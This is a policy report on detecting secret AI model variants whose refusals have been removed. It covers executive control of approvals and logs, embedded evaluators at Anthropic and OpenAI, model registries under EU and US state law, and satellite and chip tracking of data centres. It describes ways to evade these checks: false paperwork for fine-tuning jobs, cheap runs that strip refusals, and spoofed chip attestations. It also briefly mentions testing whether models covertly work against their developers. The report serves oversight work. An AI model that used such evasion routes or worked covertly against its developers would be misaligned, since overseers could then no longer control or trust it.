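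Both changes became public because Grok's users could see their effects. People were discussing the May change within hours. xAI's review process failed to prevent it, and the public had to rely on the company's account of how it happened. Outsiders would not see the answers of a variant used only by a few executives, so detecting it would depend on the internal controls that failed in this case.

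### When leaders own the controls

In Case A, an executive might be able to choose both approvers, restrict a project's records to a small group, or reassign the security staff who ask questions, all without breaking into any system. Forethought therefore recommends that developers' information security hold even against senior executives, especially where it protects models without safeguards. It accepts that a powerful leader could remove many such protections on the way to seizing power.

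Choosing approvers at random makes it harder for a chief executive to misuse access to the weights. Suppose access requires two approvers, and 2 of the 20 qualified people would approve anything the executive wanted. An executive who picks the approvers can choose those two, so the second approval adds no protection. If a computer picks two people at random, the chance that it picks both loyal ones is 2/20 × 1/19, or about 0.5%. The executive would then do better to mislead an honest approver, most easily by calling the job a safety test. Random selection can't prevent that, but the approver could later report what the executive claimed.

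Logs held by an outside party similarly make it hard to destroy the evidence later, though they don't stop the executive from giving the order. An interruption in the logs is also evidence, so if the midnight hash fails to arrive, the outside party has a reason to call the company that morning. This depends on the outside party being willing to challenge the company, and a contractor that wants its contract renewed may not be.

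Stix and colleagues propose two new bodies inside each company. An Internal Deployment Team would use technical monitoring and human review to check how staff use the most advanced models, and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would supervise decisions about that use. Staff would get different levels of access to the models according to need. Before using a new model internally, the company would also describe its capabilities and safeguards to selected employees and government agencies. This disclosure is probably the most valuable of the measures in Case A, because government officials do not work for the chief executive. The two bodies would be much weaker if the chief executive could appoint and dismiss their members.

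A company's board can usually dismiss the chief executive, which gives it more power than any auditor. But directors meet only occasionally and get most of their information from management. To use its power against a secret project, a board would need its own staff who could read the logs, or an auditor who reports to it directly.

These protections can be useful even if they can be removed. Forethought argues that leaders may consider seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity, and that some checks, such as government oversight, cannot be switched off by one leader. An executive who abolishes a well-known safeguard also has to explain why.

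### Evaluators inside the companies

A more ambitious remedy is to let outside researchers work inside the developer, with desks, laptops and passwords. Until recently, they worked mostly from what developers sent them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed part of a February 2026 Anthropic risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Its evidence included five passages missing from the public version of the report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR could use this to judge Anthropic's reasoning, but it would have had little chance of finding a project that Anthropic's leaders had left out.

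On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. The companies have since kept these promises to very different degrees.

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had admitted six METR employees. They have office space, company hardware, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR can publicly object to those redactions without revealing the withheld information.

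Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. The team has signed binding agreements and does not share its work with other METR researchers, including those working with Anthropic on other projects.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR. NDTV describes three tiers of access. In the lowest tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. In the middle tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Only the highest tier, which METR has, includes access like an employee's. SecureBio started in the lowest tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

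OpenAI had already tried a small version of this before Altman's pledge. From July 21 to August 11, the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several weaknesses. It adds that OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but that the researchers had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a broad summary was made public.

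On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations. The table compares their terms with METR's at Anthropic and with the summer pilot.

| Evaluator and company | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer pilot | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort on site | A broad summary; OpenAI could redact it, and the evaluators could not disclose the redactions themselves |
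| METR at Anthropic, six people | Roughly what internal risk teams can see | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, six people for four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints and records from one large training run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
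| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | Selected models, alignment tests, safety documents and approved researchers | No public results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Tools for studying models' inner workings during training | Some findings, though the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

These are useful projects, but they fall well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow access and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve each member of the research team and choose which employees the team meets.

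OpenAI replied that there are no agreed standards yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI also agreed not to withhold data from Apollo merely because the data could be unfavorable.

The scope of the work is a bigger obstacle to detecting a secret variant than the redactions are. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models covertly work against their developers, but in Case A the model does exactly what the company's leaders want. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An evaluator who sees only agreed models and one agreed training run is unlikely to find an unlisted copy of the weights.

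If an OpenAI employee outside the approved group approaches Apollo's researchers, the researchers must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. That would discourage someone who wanted to report an executive's project quietly, a problem not limited to evaluators. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

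METR's position at Anthropic is much better. Its six people can walk around the offices and staff can talk to them freely, so they might hear about a project that technical monitoring would not reveal. But their access is modeled on that of Anthropic's risk teams, so METR might also miss a project that executives hid from those teams. Evaluators would need direct access to scheduler entries and weight-access logs for the whole company, including projects that most staff can't open, to close this gap.

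Evaluators would also need time. In the earlier example of a laboratory with 5,000 legitimate fine-tuning jobs in 90 days, six evaluators who each checked five jobs a day would need about 167 working days to check them all, but only two days to check the 51 jobs without a matching declaration. Evaluators are therefore most useful when an automatic system has already narrowed the list, though that list would omit a secret job with complete but false paperwork.

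The investigation after the Hugging Face attack shows that a large volume of records can be hard to review. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. They knew which incident they were investigating, a large advantage over someone checking whether anything is wrong.

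Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that bank examiners work for a government with legal powers, while METR is on site because Anthropic agreed to it. Both companies also choose their own evaluators.

### The auditor in the White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The accord is one page long and voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

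Under the accord, each company promised four layers of oversight. Technical controls monitor its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator also checks them, and an independent board committee receives reports from both the internal team and the external reviewer. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe one method of testing. The companies are supposed to meet regularly to develop standards.

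More than two months later, much of this had not yet been done. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed at a meeting on December 3 to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. They would also aim to have the board committees meet by the end of January. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI had already said its four assessments supported its commitments under the accord. Anthropic's agreement with METR goes further than the accord seems to require.

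An external auditor and an independent board committee could together help in Case A, because the auditor would have someone other than the chief executive to report to. How much this helps will depend on what the companies ask the auditors to examine. The accord's controls concern cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. An auditor could confirm that all of these controls work on every model the company lists without checking whether the list is complete. Comparing the list with the weight-access logs would add fairly little work, but the accord lets the companies being audited decide whether to include it.

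## Model registries and reporting duties

The White House accord lets each company decide whether an auditor compares the company's list of models with its logs. A legislature could make such a list compulsory. A model registry is an official list of AI models that includes facts developers must supply about each one. Some rules require developers to register companies, training runs or clusters instead, which changes what the registry can reveal.

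| What goes on the list | Typical entry | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Names, addresses, owners, contacts | New York's RAISE Act |
| Model | Training compute and how the developer estimated it | Notifications under the EU's AI Act |
| Training run | Planned size and purpose | The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues |
| Cluster | Location and computing capacity | US Executive Order 14110, now rescinded |

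A company could truthfully register itself, its cluster and its public model, and still have a secret variant that it isn't required to register.

A registry alone can't reveal an undisclosed training run, because it relies on developers to report their own runs. It can help investigators check a run they already suspect, just as police can look up the plate of a suspicious car in a vehicle register.

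A law could require developers to register every unrestricted version of a frontier model, with its hash and purpose. If an engineer then found an unlisted version, the missing entry would be a violation whatever the file was for. Without such a law, the executives could call the file a test model, and nobody could easily disprove this. If they had registered it as a test model, a witness or a log could later contradict that formal statement. Registration would therefore make a report of wrongdoing easier to believe, but somebody would still have to find the evidence.

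This works only if the law requires an entry for the variant. The table shows whether a developer would have to report an internal fine-tune that removes refusals from a model it has already registered.

| Rules | In force | Training compute that triggers them | Would the developer have to report the variant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Rescinded January 2025 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Probably not, unless officials asked |
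| EU AI Act | Since August 2025 for these models | 10²⁵ FLOP for the strictest duties | Not separately |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Only in a risk summary, if the developer assessed the variant |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | 10²⁶ FLOP | As in California |
| Illinois' SB 315 | From January 2027, with audits from 2028 | 10²⁶ FLOP | As in California, but an auditor checks compliance |
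| China's generative AI measures | Since August 2023 | None | Not unless the developer offers it to the public |

### The European test for modified models

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP of compute poses "systemic risk", its term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that level or of learning that it will. Developers allocate compute in advance, so the notice can be due before training ends. In the notice, the developer gives the compute to two significant figures and explains the estimate.

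Whether a modified version needs its own notice depends on who modified it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model that its original developer modifies after the start of pre-training still counts as the same model. A law firm's summary, Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), gives the same interpretation. In Case A, the executives' variant would therefore legally be the same model as the public one, and the company would not have to notify anyone again.

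The company's existing duties therefore also cover the variant. The company must assess and reduce the model's systemic risks throughout its life, and keep technical documentation up to date in case the Commission's AI Office requests it. A company whose risk assessment described only the public version would probably be breaking these rules, but the AI Office might not know to ask about the variant. The office expects to send more requests, including about modifications, to companies that have not signed an approved code of practice.

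A different test applies when someone other than the original developer modifies the model, such as a company that has obtained a copy of the weights. That company takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the model has systemic risk and the company can't estimate the original compute, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The short removal run, at 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, is about 1/110,000 of that fallback threshold, and less than one five-millionth of the threshold for a model that took as much compute as Grok 4. Even the thorough redo of the fine-tuning, at 3 × 10²² FLOP, would reach only 1/110 of the fallback threshold.

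Fine-tuning the example model of 50 billion active parameters would reach the lower trigger only after about 11 trillion tokens, and the short run uses 100 million. That run would exceed a third of the original model's training compute only if the original model had used less than 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a thousandth of the level at which the Commission normally starts to treat a model as general-purpose.

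The European Commission deliberately set a high threshold. According to its *General FAQ*, most fine-tuning will not create a developer's duties. In its guidelines, the Commission uses compute as a rough measure of how much a modification changes a model, and acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the threshold. A compute threshold is reasonable for new skills, which usually take a lot of training, but removing refusals takes very little.

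The guidelines leave some room for a stricter reading. The test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third figure is only "indicative". Removing every refusal from a model that can help with weapons could plausibly change its systemic risk. The Commission could argue this even for a very small run, although its guidelines are not binding and the EU's Court of Justice would have the final word.

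Under the guidelines, a developer can't use its model's safeguards to argue that the model should be exempt from the systemic-risk category, because the European Commission considers such a model risky even with safeguards in place. This stops developers from using weak filters to avoid regulation. But a model also stays in the same category when it loses its safeguards, so regulators can't detect the loss from the model's category.

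The duties also apply only if a model is "on the market". Purely internal use can count as being on the market if it is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. A company could therefore have duties for a model it never released, but a foreign state building one in secret (Case C) would not have to file anything in Europe.

### California, New York and Illinois

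The three state laws share most of their wording. Each puts most of its duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a report when they "deploy" a new or substantially modified model. Deploying means making the model available to a third party, and sharing it mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count. An internal variant therefore needs no public report, even if outside testers receive a copy.

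The reporting duty that comes closest to covering a secret variant with its safeguards removed is in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from using their models internally. Because the duty covers only assessments, a company that never assessed the secret variant has nothing to summarize.

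A large developer must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company manages risks from internal use, how it reviews safeguards before using a model extensively, and how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorized changes by insiders. Creating a secret variant might violate the framework, depending on how specific its commitments are. If the framework lets the chief executive authorize any modification, a variant made on the chief executive's orders might not violate it.

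California also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Suppose a company tells the state that every internal copy of its model refuses requests for help with biological weapons, while its executives use one that doesn't. A log or a witness could show that the statement was false. A vague summary that left out the executives' copy would be much harder to prosecute. But when developers redact a document they publish, the law requires them to keep the full text for five years, and investigators can compare that text with the logs.

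Incident reporting is less useful. California counts unauthorized access to, or modification or theft of, a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A developer whose weights were stolen in Case B might therefore not have to report the theft under this rule. The European AI Office expects reports of serious thefts even if nobody is hurt.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to register by filing a statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator, and to renew it at least every two years. The statement lists the company's names, its main address and New York offices, its major owners and three contacts. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed. The statement does not have to list models, training runs or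 clusters, so a company could register correctly and still have any number of unlisted model variants.

New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a briefing from the law firm Wiley. The amended version, including the duty to file a statement, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

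New York may have the easiest route to a better registry. Its new office can decide what other information the statement must contain, and can consider adding reporting requirements by regulation. The office could therefore try to make developers list unrestricted variants without waiting for a new law, though they might challenge this in court. The requirement would not apply to a state agency in Case B, because the act defines a "person" as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental group.

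Illinois has the strictest rules for checking compliance. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency from January 2027, according to a summary by the technology distributor Carahsoft. From 2028, they must also hire an independent auditor every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires this. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act and assesses its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

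The Illinois Senate's version of the bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives more detail about how an audit would work. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

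These terms are stronger than those of the voluntary White House accord. An auditor testing the controls on weights could reasonably ask for the access logs and look for files that match no approved model. But the Senate's text doesn't require this search, and the developer still chooses the auditor. Audits are also slow. If the auditor visits once a year, a variant made on a random date would exist for six months, on average, before the next visit.

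### The American federal order and China's filing rules

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, came closer to a national registry than any of the state laws. It told the Commerce Department to require companies developing powerful models to report their training plans, their safety test results, and who owned and held the weights. The requirement applied mainly to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and companies could not avoid it by adding safeguards against dangerous uses.

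In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports from any company that planned a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP within six months. The removal run would have been about three million times too small to trigger a report. A company that was already reporting might have had to disclose a variant with its safeguards removed if officials asked about the company's other activities or who held its model weights. President Trump rescinded the executive order behind the proposal on January 20, 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

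The order would also have required anyone who acquired or owned a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, to report its location and capacity. These reports could have helped outsiders check claims about the largest sites, but would not have helped them find the 256 chips in the example.

China regulates AI services through its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (2023), which require companies whose public services could influence opinion or mobilize people to pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. Unusually, officials also consider whether the model refuses certain questions. A 2024 technical standard, TC260-003, calls for a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should decline to answer, and a refusal rate of at least 95% on questions sampled from it. Many of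 these questions concern political content, so a high refusal rate does not show that a model is safe in other ways.

A version that refused nothing would fail this test, but the measures do not cover models that companies develop or use without offering them to the public in mainland China. A company would therefore not have to file an internal variant. The authorities could still learn of it in other ways, since they have a lot of power over Chinese companies.

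### Penalties and enforcement

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. New York's limit rises to $3 million for repeat violations, and Carahsoft gives the same amounts for Illinois. New York also charges developers $1,000 a day for failing to file its disclosure statement. For the smallest company covered by most of the duties, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. These penalties are unlikely to deter executives who think a secret model could help them take over a government, but an investigation could still expose them.

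The EU can impose much larger fines, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. The Commission can also demand information, evaluate models itself, and order companies to withdraw them from the market. These powers would be more useful than a fine for finding a variant, if officials had a reason to use them.

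There has been little enforcement so far. The EU's power to fine these developers began only on August 2, 2026, and companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. New York's and Illinois' duties mostly start in 2027 or later. California has had the longest time to act, but its law is less than a year old. Predictions about how regulators would treat a secret internal variant therefore still rest mostly on the wording of the laws.

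### Registering variants, safeguards or clusters

The most direct remedy would be to register variants regardless of how much compute went into them. An entry could contain the file's hash, the model it came from, its purpose, the people allowed to use it and a deletion date. This would take little work if the rule covered only versions that developers deliberately made unrestricted, since a safety report may mention just a few. If the rule covered every saved file, the laboratory in the earlier example, with 5,000 fine-tuning jobs, would have to register 100,000 checkpoints every 90 days.

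Deciding which files count as unrestricted is difficult. A regulator could, for example, require registration of any version that refuses far fewer high-risk prompts than the released model. In SecureBio's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts. In a test of 200 prompts, chance alone would typically move that figure by about three percentage points, so a rule triggered by a 20-point drop would cause few false alarms.

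Such a test would be cheap to run. Testing all 100,000 checkpoints would take 20 million answers. At 100 trillion operations each, that is 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about 1,400 H100-hours, costing roughly $2,800 at the rental price used earlier. Even if generating the answers were ten times less efficient than training, the main cost would be paying people to check the scoring and explain the exceptions. But the test would miss narrow changes, such as the secret loyalties that Lamerton and Roger trained into small models.

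A register of model files can't cover every unrestricted variant, because developers can switch off outer filters or change a model's instructions without altering its weights. Developers could instead report each decision to run a model without its usual safeguards. But they run models this way constantly for testing, so the regulator would receive many similar notices and struggle to spot a false one. A monthly list of approved test projects would be easier to read, though an executive could add a false project to it.

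Companies could also fairly object that a list of unrestricted models and their locations would be valuable to thieves. Regulators could reduce this risk by storing only hashes and leaving the locations in the developer's own records. California already restricts reports on internal use to officials who need them and exempts the reports from its public-records law.

However, a confidential list is less useful to an engineer who finds a strange file and wants to know whether it is registered. The regulator could let employees submit the file's hash and receive a yes or no answer. A junior employee could then check an executive's explanation without asking anyone at the company. This would reveal almost nothing to a thief, who would already need the file to calculate its hash.

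Registering clusters would be more useful when the variant is outside the developer's control. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit anyone from having more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored facilities. That much hardware cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limit is more than 6,000 times lower than the one in Biden's order, so it would cover far more universities and small companies. Sixteen H100s could do the computation in the short removal run in about 80 minutes, so even this limit would miss some clusters large enough for that run.

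With a cluster register, inspectors in Cases B and C would not have to prove what an undeclared site had been doing, because operating it undeclared would already be a violation. But a state that wants to hide a cluster will not register it, so other governments would have to find it themselves.

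## Finding and inspecting data centers

Other governments would have to work out where an unregistered cluster is, how many chips it holds and what those chips are doing. Answering each question takes different tools. A satellite image can help locate a large site and give a rough idea of its size, but it can't show which programs are running inside.

| Tool | Where is the site? | How many chips does it hold? | What are the chips doing? |
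|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Good for large sites, once someone knows roughly where to look | A rough estimate | Nothing |
| Permits and company statements | Often an address | Planned power, and sometimes a number of chips | Only what the company claims |
| Sales records and chip registries | The last recorded address | The number on record | Nothing |
| Location checks by signal delay | A country or region | The number that reply | Nothing |
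| On-site inspection | Confirms a known site | An accurate count | Little, without access to the computers or records |

### Estimating a site's size from its cooling

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and large AI data centers need so much cooling that the equipment usually stands outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers use this equipment to estimate the size of the sites in its public database. They first learn of most sites from news reports, company announcements, social media and other databases, then look in satellite images for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. This combination distinguishes an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. In one case, they read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, searched images of the county for freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings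 there because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

The main calculation is short:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity available to the computers, and the overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as lights and power supplies. The researchers estimate each unit's capacity from its type, size and fans, using the specifications of hundreds of products. The number of chips is the IT power divided by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server's power.

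At one building of Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Their model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW of cooling. If the building used 1.1 times as much power as its computers, the computers could use about 191 MW. That would be enough for 160,000 H100s at roughly 1.2 kW each, although Google mostly uses chips of its own design.

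Most estimates are less accurate than this. Product specifications suggest that a site's real cooling capacity could be half or double what the model predicts. The model's results were between 77% and 118% of the figures the researchers had for comparison, but they had tuned the model on those same figures, so it may be less accurate on new sites. They think 80% of their power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying equipment can cause a much larger error. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an impossible estimate of 1.5 GW.

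Permits and company statements can narrow the range of estimates for a data center's power. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave estimates between 139 and 190 MW, and the researchers settled on 147 MW.

These estimates are precise enough to distinguish a huge data center from a medium-sized one, but too rough to reveal a group of chips as small as the 256 needed for the short removal run. Epoch AI puts the Abilene site at about 1.02 million H100-equivalents. If that estimate is off by a factor of up to 1.4 in either direction, the real number could be anywhere from 730,000 to 1.43 million.

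On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its data center database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The database had grown from 13 sites to 96 in about a year. The researchers concentrate on large, recent sites, mostly in the United States, so the missing sites aren't necessarily secret. They warn that many sites below 100 MW could together provide significant computing capacity, and that they often don't know who is renting the chips at a site they have measured.

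The 46% figure is also not the researchers' chance of finding a secret data center. They depend heavily on owners announcing their projects and applying for permits, and a state hiding a data center might do neither.

### Company claims and aerial evidence

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of two sites with the official record. In October 2024, Khazna Data Centers announced that it had broken ground on a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. A free satellite image from the day before showed disturbed earth and the outline of the site, which confirmed the announcement.

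Khazna's next claim was less reliable. On April 21, 2025, it announced that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from April 3 showed unfinished foundations, and the steel seemed to be nearing completion only in August. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase. Khazna had also first promised a working data center by the third quarter of 2025, but later gave December 2026 for the "initial project phase".

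The other site was xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis. The company had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 in spring 2025. After residents complained, xAI began removing the extra ones. Officials approved 15 permanent turbines in July, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

Both examples show that outsiders can catch a false or outdated claim about a building, but neither company was hiding the site, and finding a secret one would be much harder. The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite images better for following construction than for discovering data centers, because a data center can look like any other large industrial building. Smaller data centers may occupy existing buildings and have no distinctive features. Once a site is finished, little changes on the outside, and cars in the parking lot show only that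 staff are probably there.

Heat-sensitive satellites may help inspect finished sites. HotSat-2, which the company SatVu launched in March 2026, can distinguish features about 3.5 meters across. It might show that a data center is operating, but not whether its chips are training a model or running one for customers.

### Why track chips instead of buildings

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart recommend that governments rely mainly on tracking chips and search for hidden buildings as a supplement. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and about 500 data centers worldwide already have more than 10 MW. A state could put the cluster in one of them without building anything new. The amount of computing chips do per watt also grows about 1.6 times each year, so after three years the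 same computing needs about a quarter of the power.

Most data centers have no AI chips, and other kinds of computing accounted for more than 80% of the industry's electricity use when Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024. Inspectors who went from building to building would waste much of their time and needlessly ask to enter many sensitive government sites. Chips are easier to track because few factories make the most advanced ones. Scher and Thiergart would still monitor construction, and they think searching for buildings may work if only clusters of more than about 50,000 chips matter.

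Tracking starts with a registry that lists each chip's owner, as in Shavit's design, and its location. The registry's accuracy depends on the latest reports, so someone has to check it in person or remotely.

The remote check uses the same kind of signed reply as attestation, but a trusted server also measures how long the reply takes. No signal can travel faster than light, so the time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

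maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 km away, so it can't be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km from Singapore. A slow reply is harder to interpret, because a busy network can delay a message from a nearby chip. The check also gives only the chip's general area, not the building it is in.

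The weak point is the chip's secret key, because anyone who extracted it could make another machine reply in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could protect their keys from the most capable states, and expected designing and testing better chips to take at least two years. Adding a secure processor to existing chips might be faster, but engineers would need physical access to every chip.

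### Chip-location rules and products in 2026

American lawmakers have taken up chip tracking mainly to stop smuggling to China, rather than to detect secret training runs. On December 3, 2026, their main proposal, the Chip Security Act, received the last approval it needed for inclusion in the annual defense bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the defense bill.

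Huizenga's June draft, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require a way to verify whether AI chips sent abroad have gone to forbidden destinations. Companies could use regular on-site audits, statements from a trusted firm that controls the chips, or location checks based on signal delay. The draft does not direct the department to require a remote off switch or to apply the rules to chips inside the United States, so an American developer's domestic cluster would be outside its scope.

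Companies disagree about whether remote tracking is practical. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this.

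Some Nvidia customers already use its Fleet Intelligence software, which reports where their chips are and how they are working. Customers install the software themselves, and at first it was voluntary. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, pointed out that this made it a poor defense against smuggling, because operators could decline to use it. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software at "neoclouds", companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, outside the United States.

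TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery. It says Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers who don't comply. Even if all 100,000 chips are H100s, they are less than 1% of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by late 2025. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the software can also confirm cryptographically that chips from Nvidia's two latest generations are genuine.

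A chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it, since a customer in one country can rent chips in another. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19 is meant to restrict this kind of remote access. It gives cloud companies a reason to find out who their customers are, but it doesn't require anyone to check whether a model still refuses harmful requests.

### Two smuggling investigations

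Sales records can point investigators to missing chips even when nobody has found the data center holding them. C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, examined transactions from 2022 to 2025 and linked $4.6 billion in hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. American and Singaporean authorities have spent more than a year investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says his company has counted every one of its chips there.

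If Huang is right, the count resolves the suspicion about where the chips are. It does not show who has used them, and only repeated counts would show that they are still in place.

The other case became public through an American indictment in March 2026. Prosecutors allege that an intermediary in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that about $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100-equivalents, $510 million would buy roughly 16,000 of them. The indictment also accuses the defendants of using replica servers to deceive inspectors. No court has ruled on these claims yet, but they are a good reason for inspectors to test chips as well as count them.

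Financial rewards may bring more chip smuggling cases to light. The US Senate has passed a bill that would pay people who report smuggling 10–30% of the resulting fines, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The House of Representatives still had to vote on it. The rewards could encourage reports from people who don't work for AI developers, such as shipping agents, resellers and the technicians who install servers.

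### What an inspection involves

If a state declares a data center with 100,000 H100s, foreign inspectors could start by comparing the building with its plans, walking through each room and tracing the electricity supply and cooling pipes. A locked room with heavy power cables and no declared chips would need an explanation.

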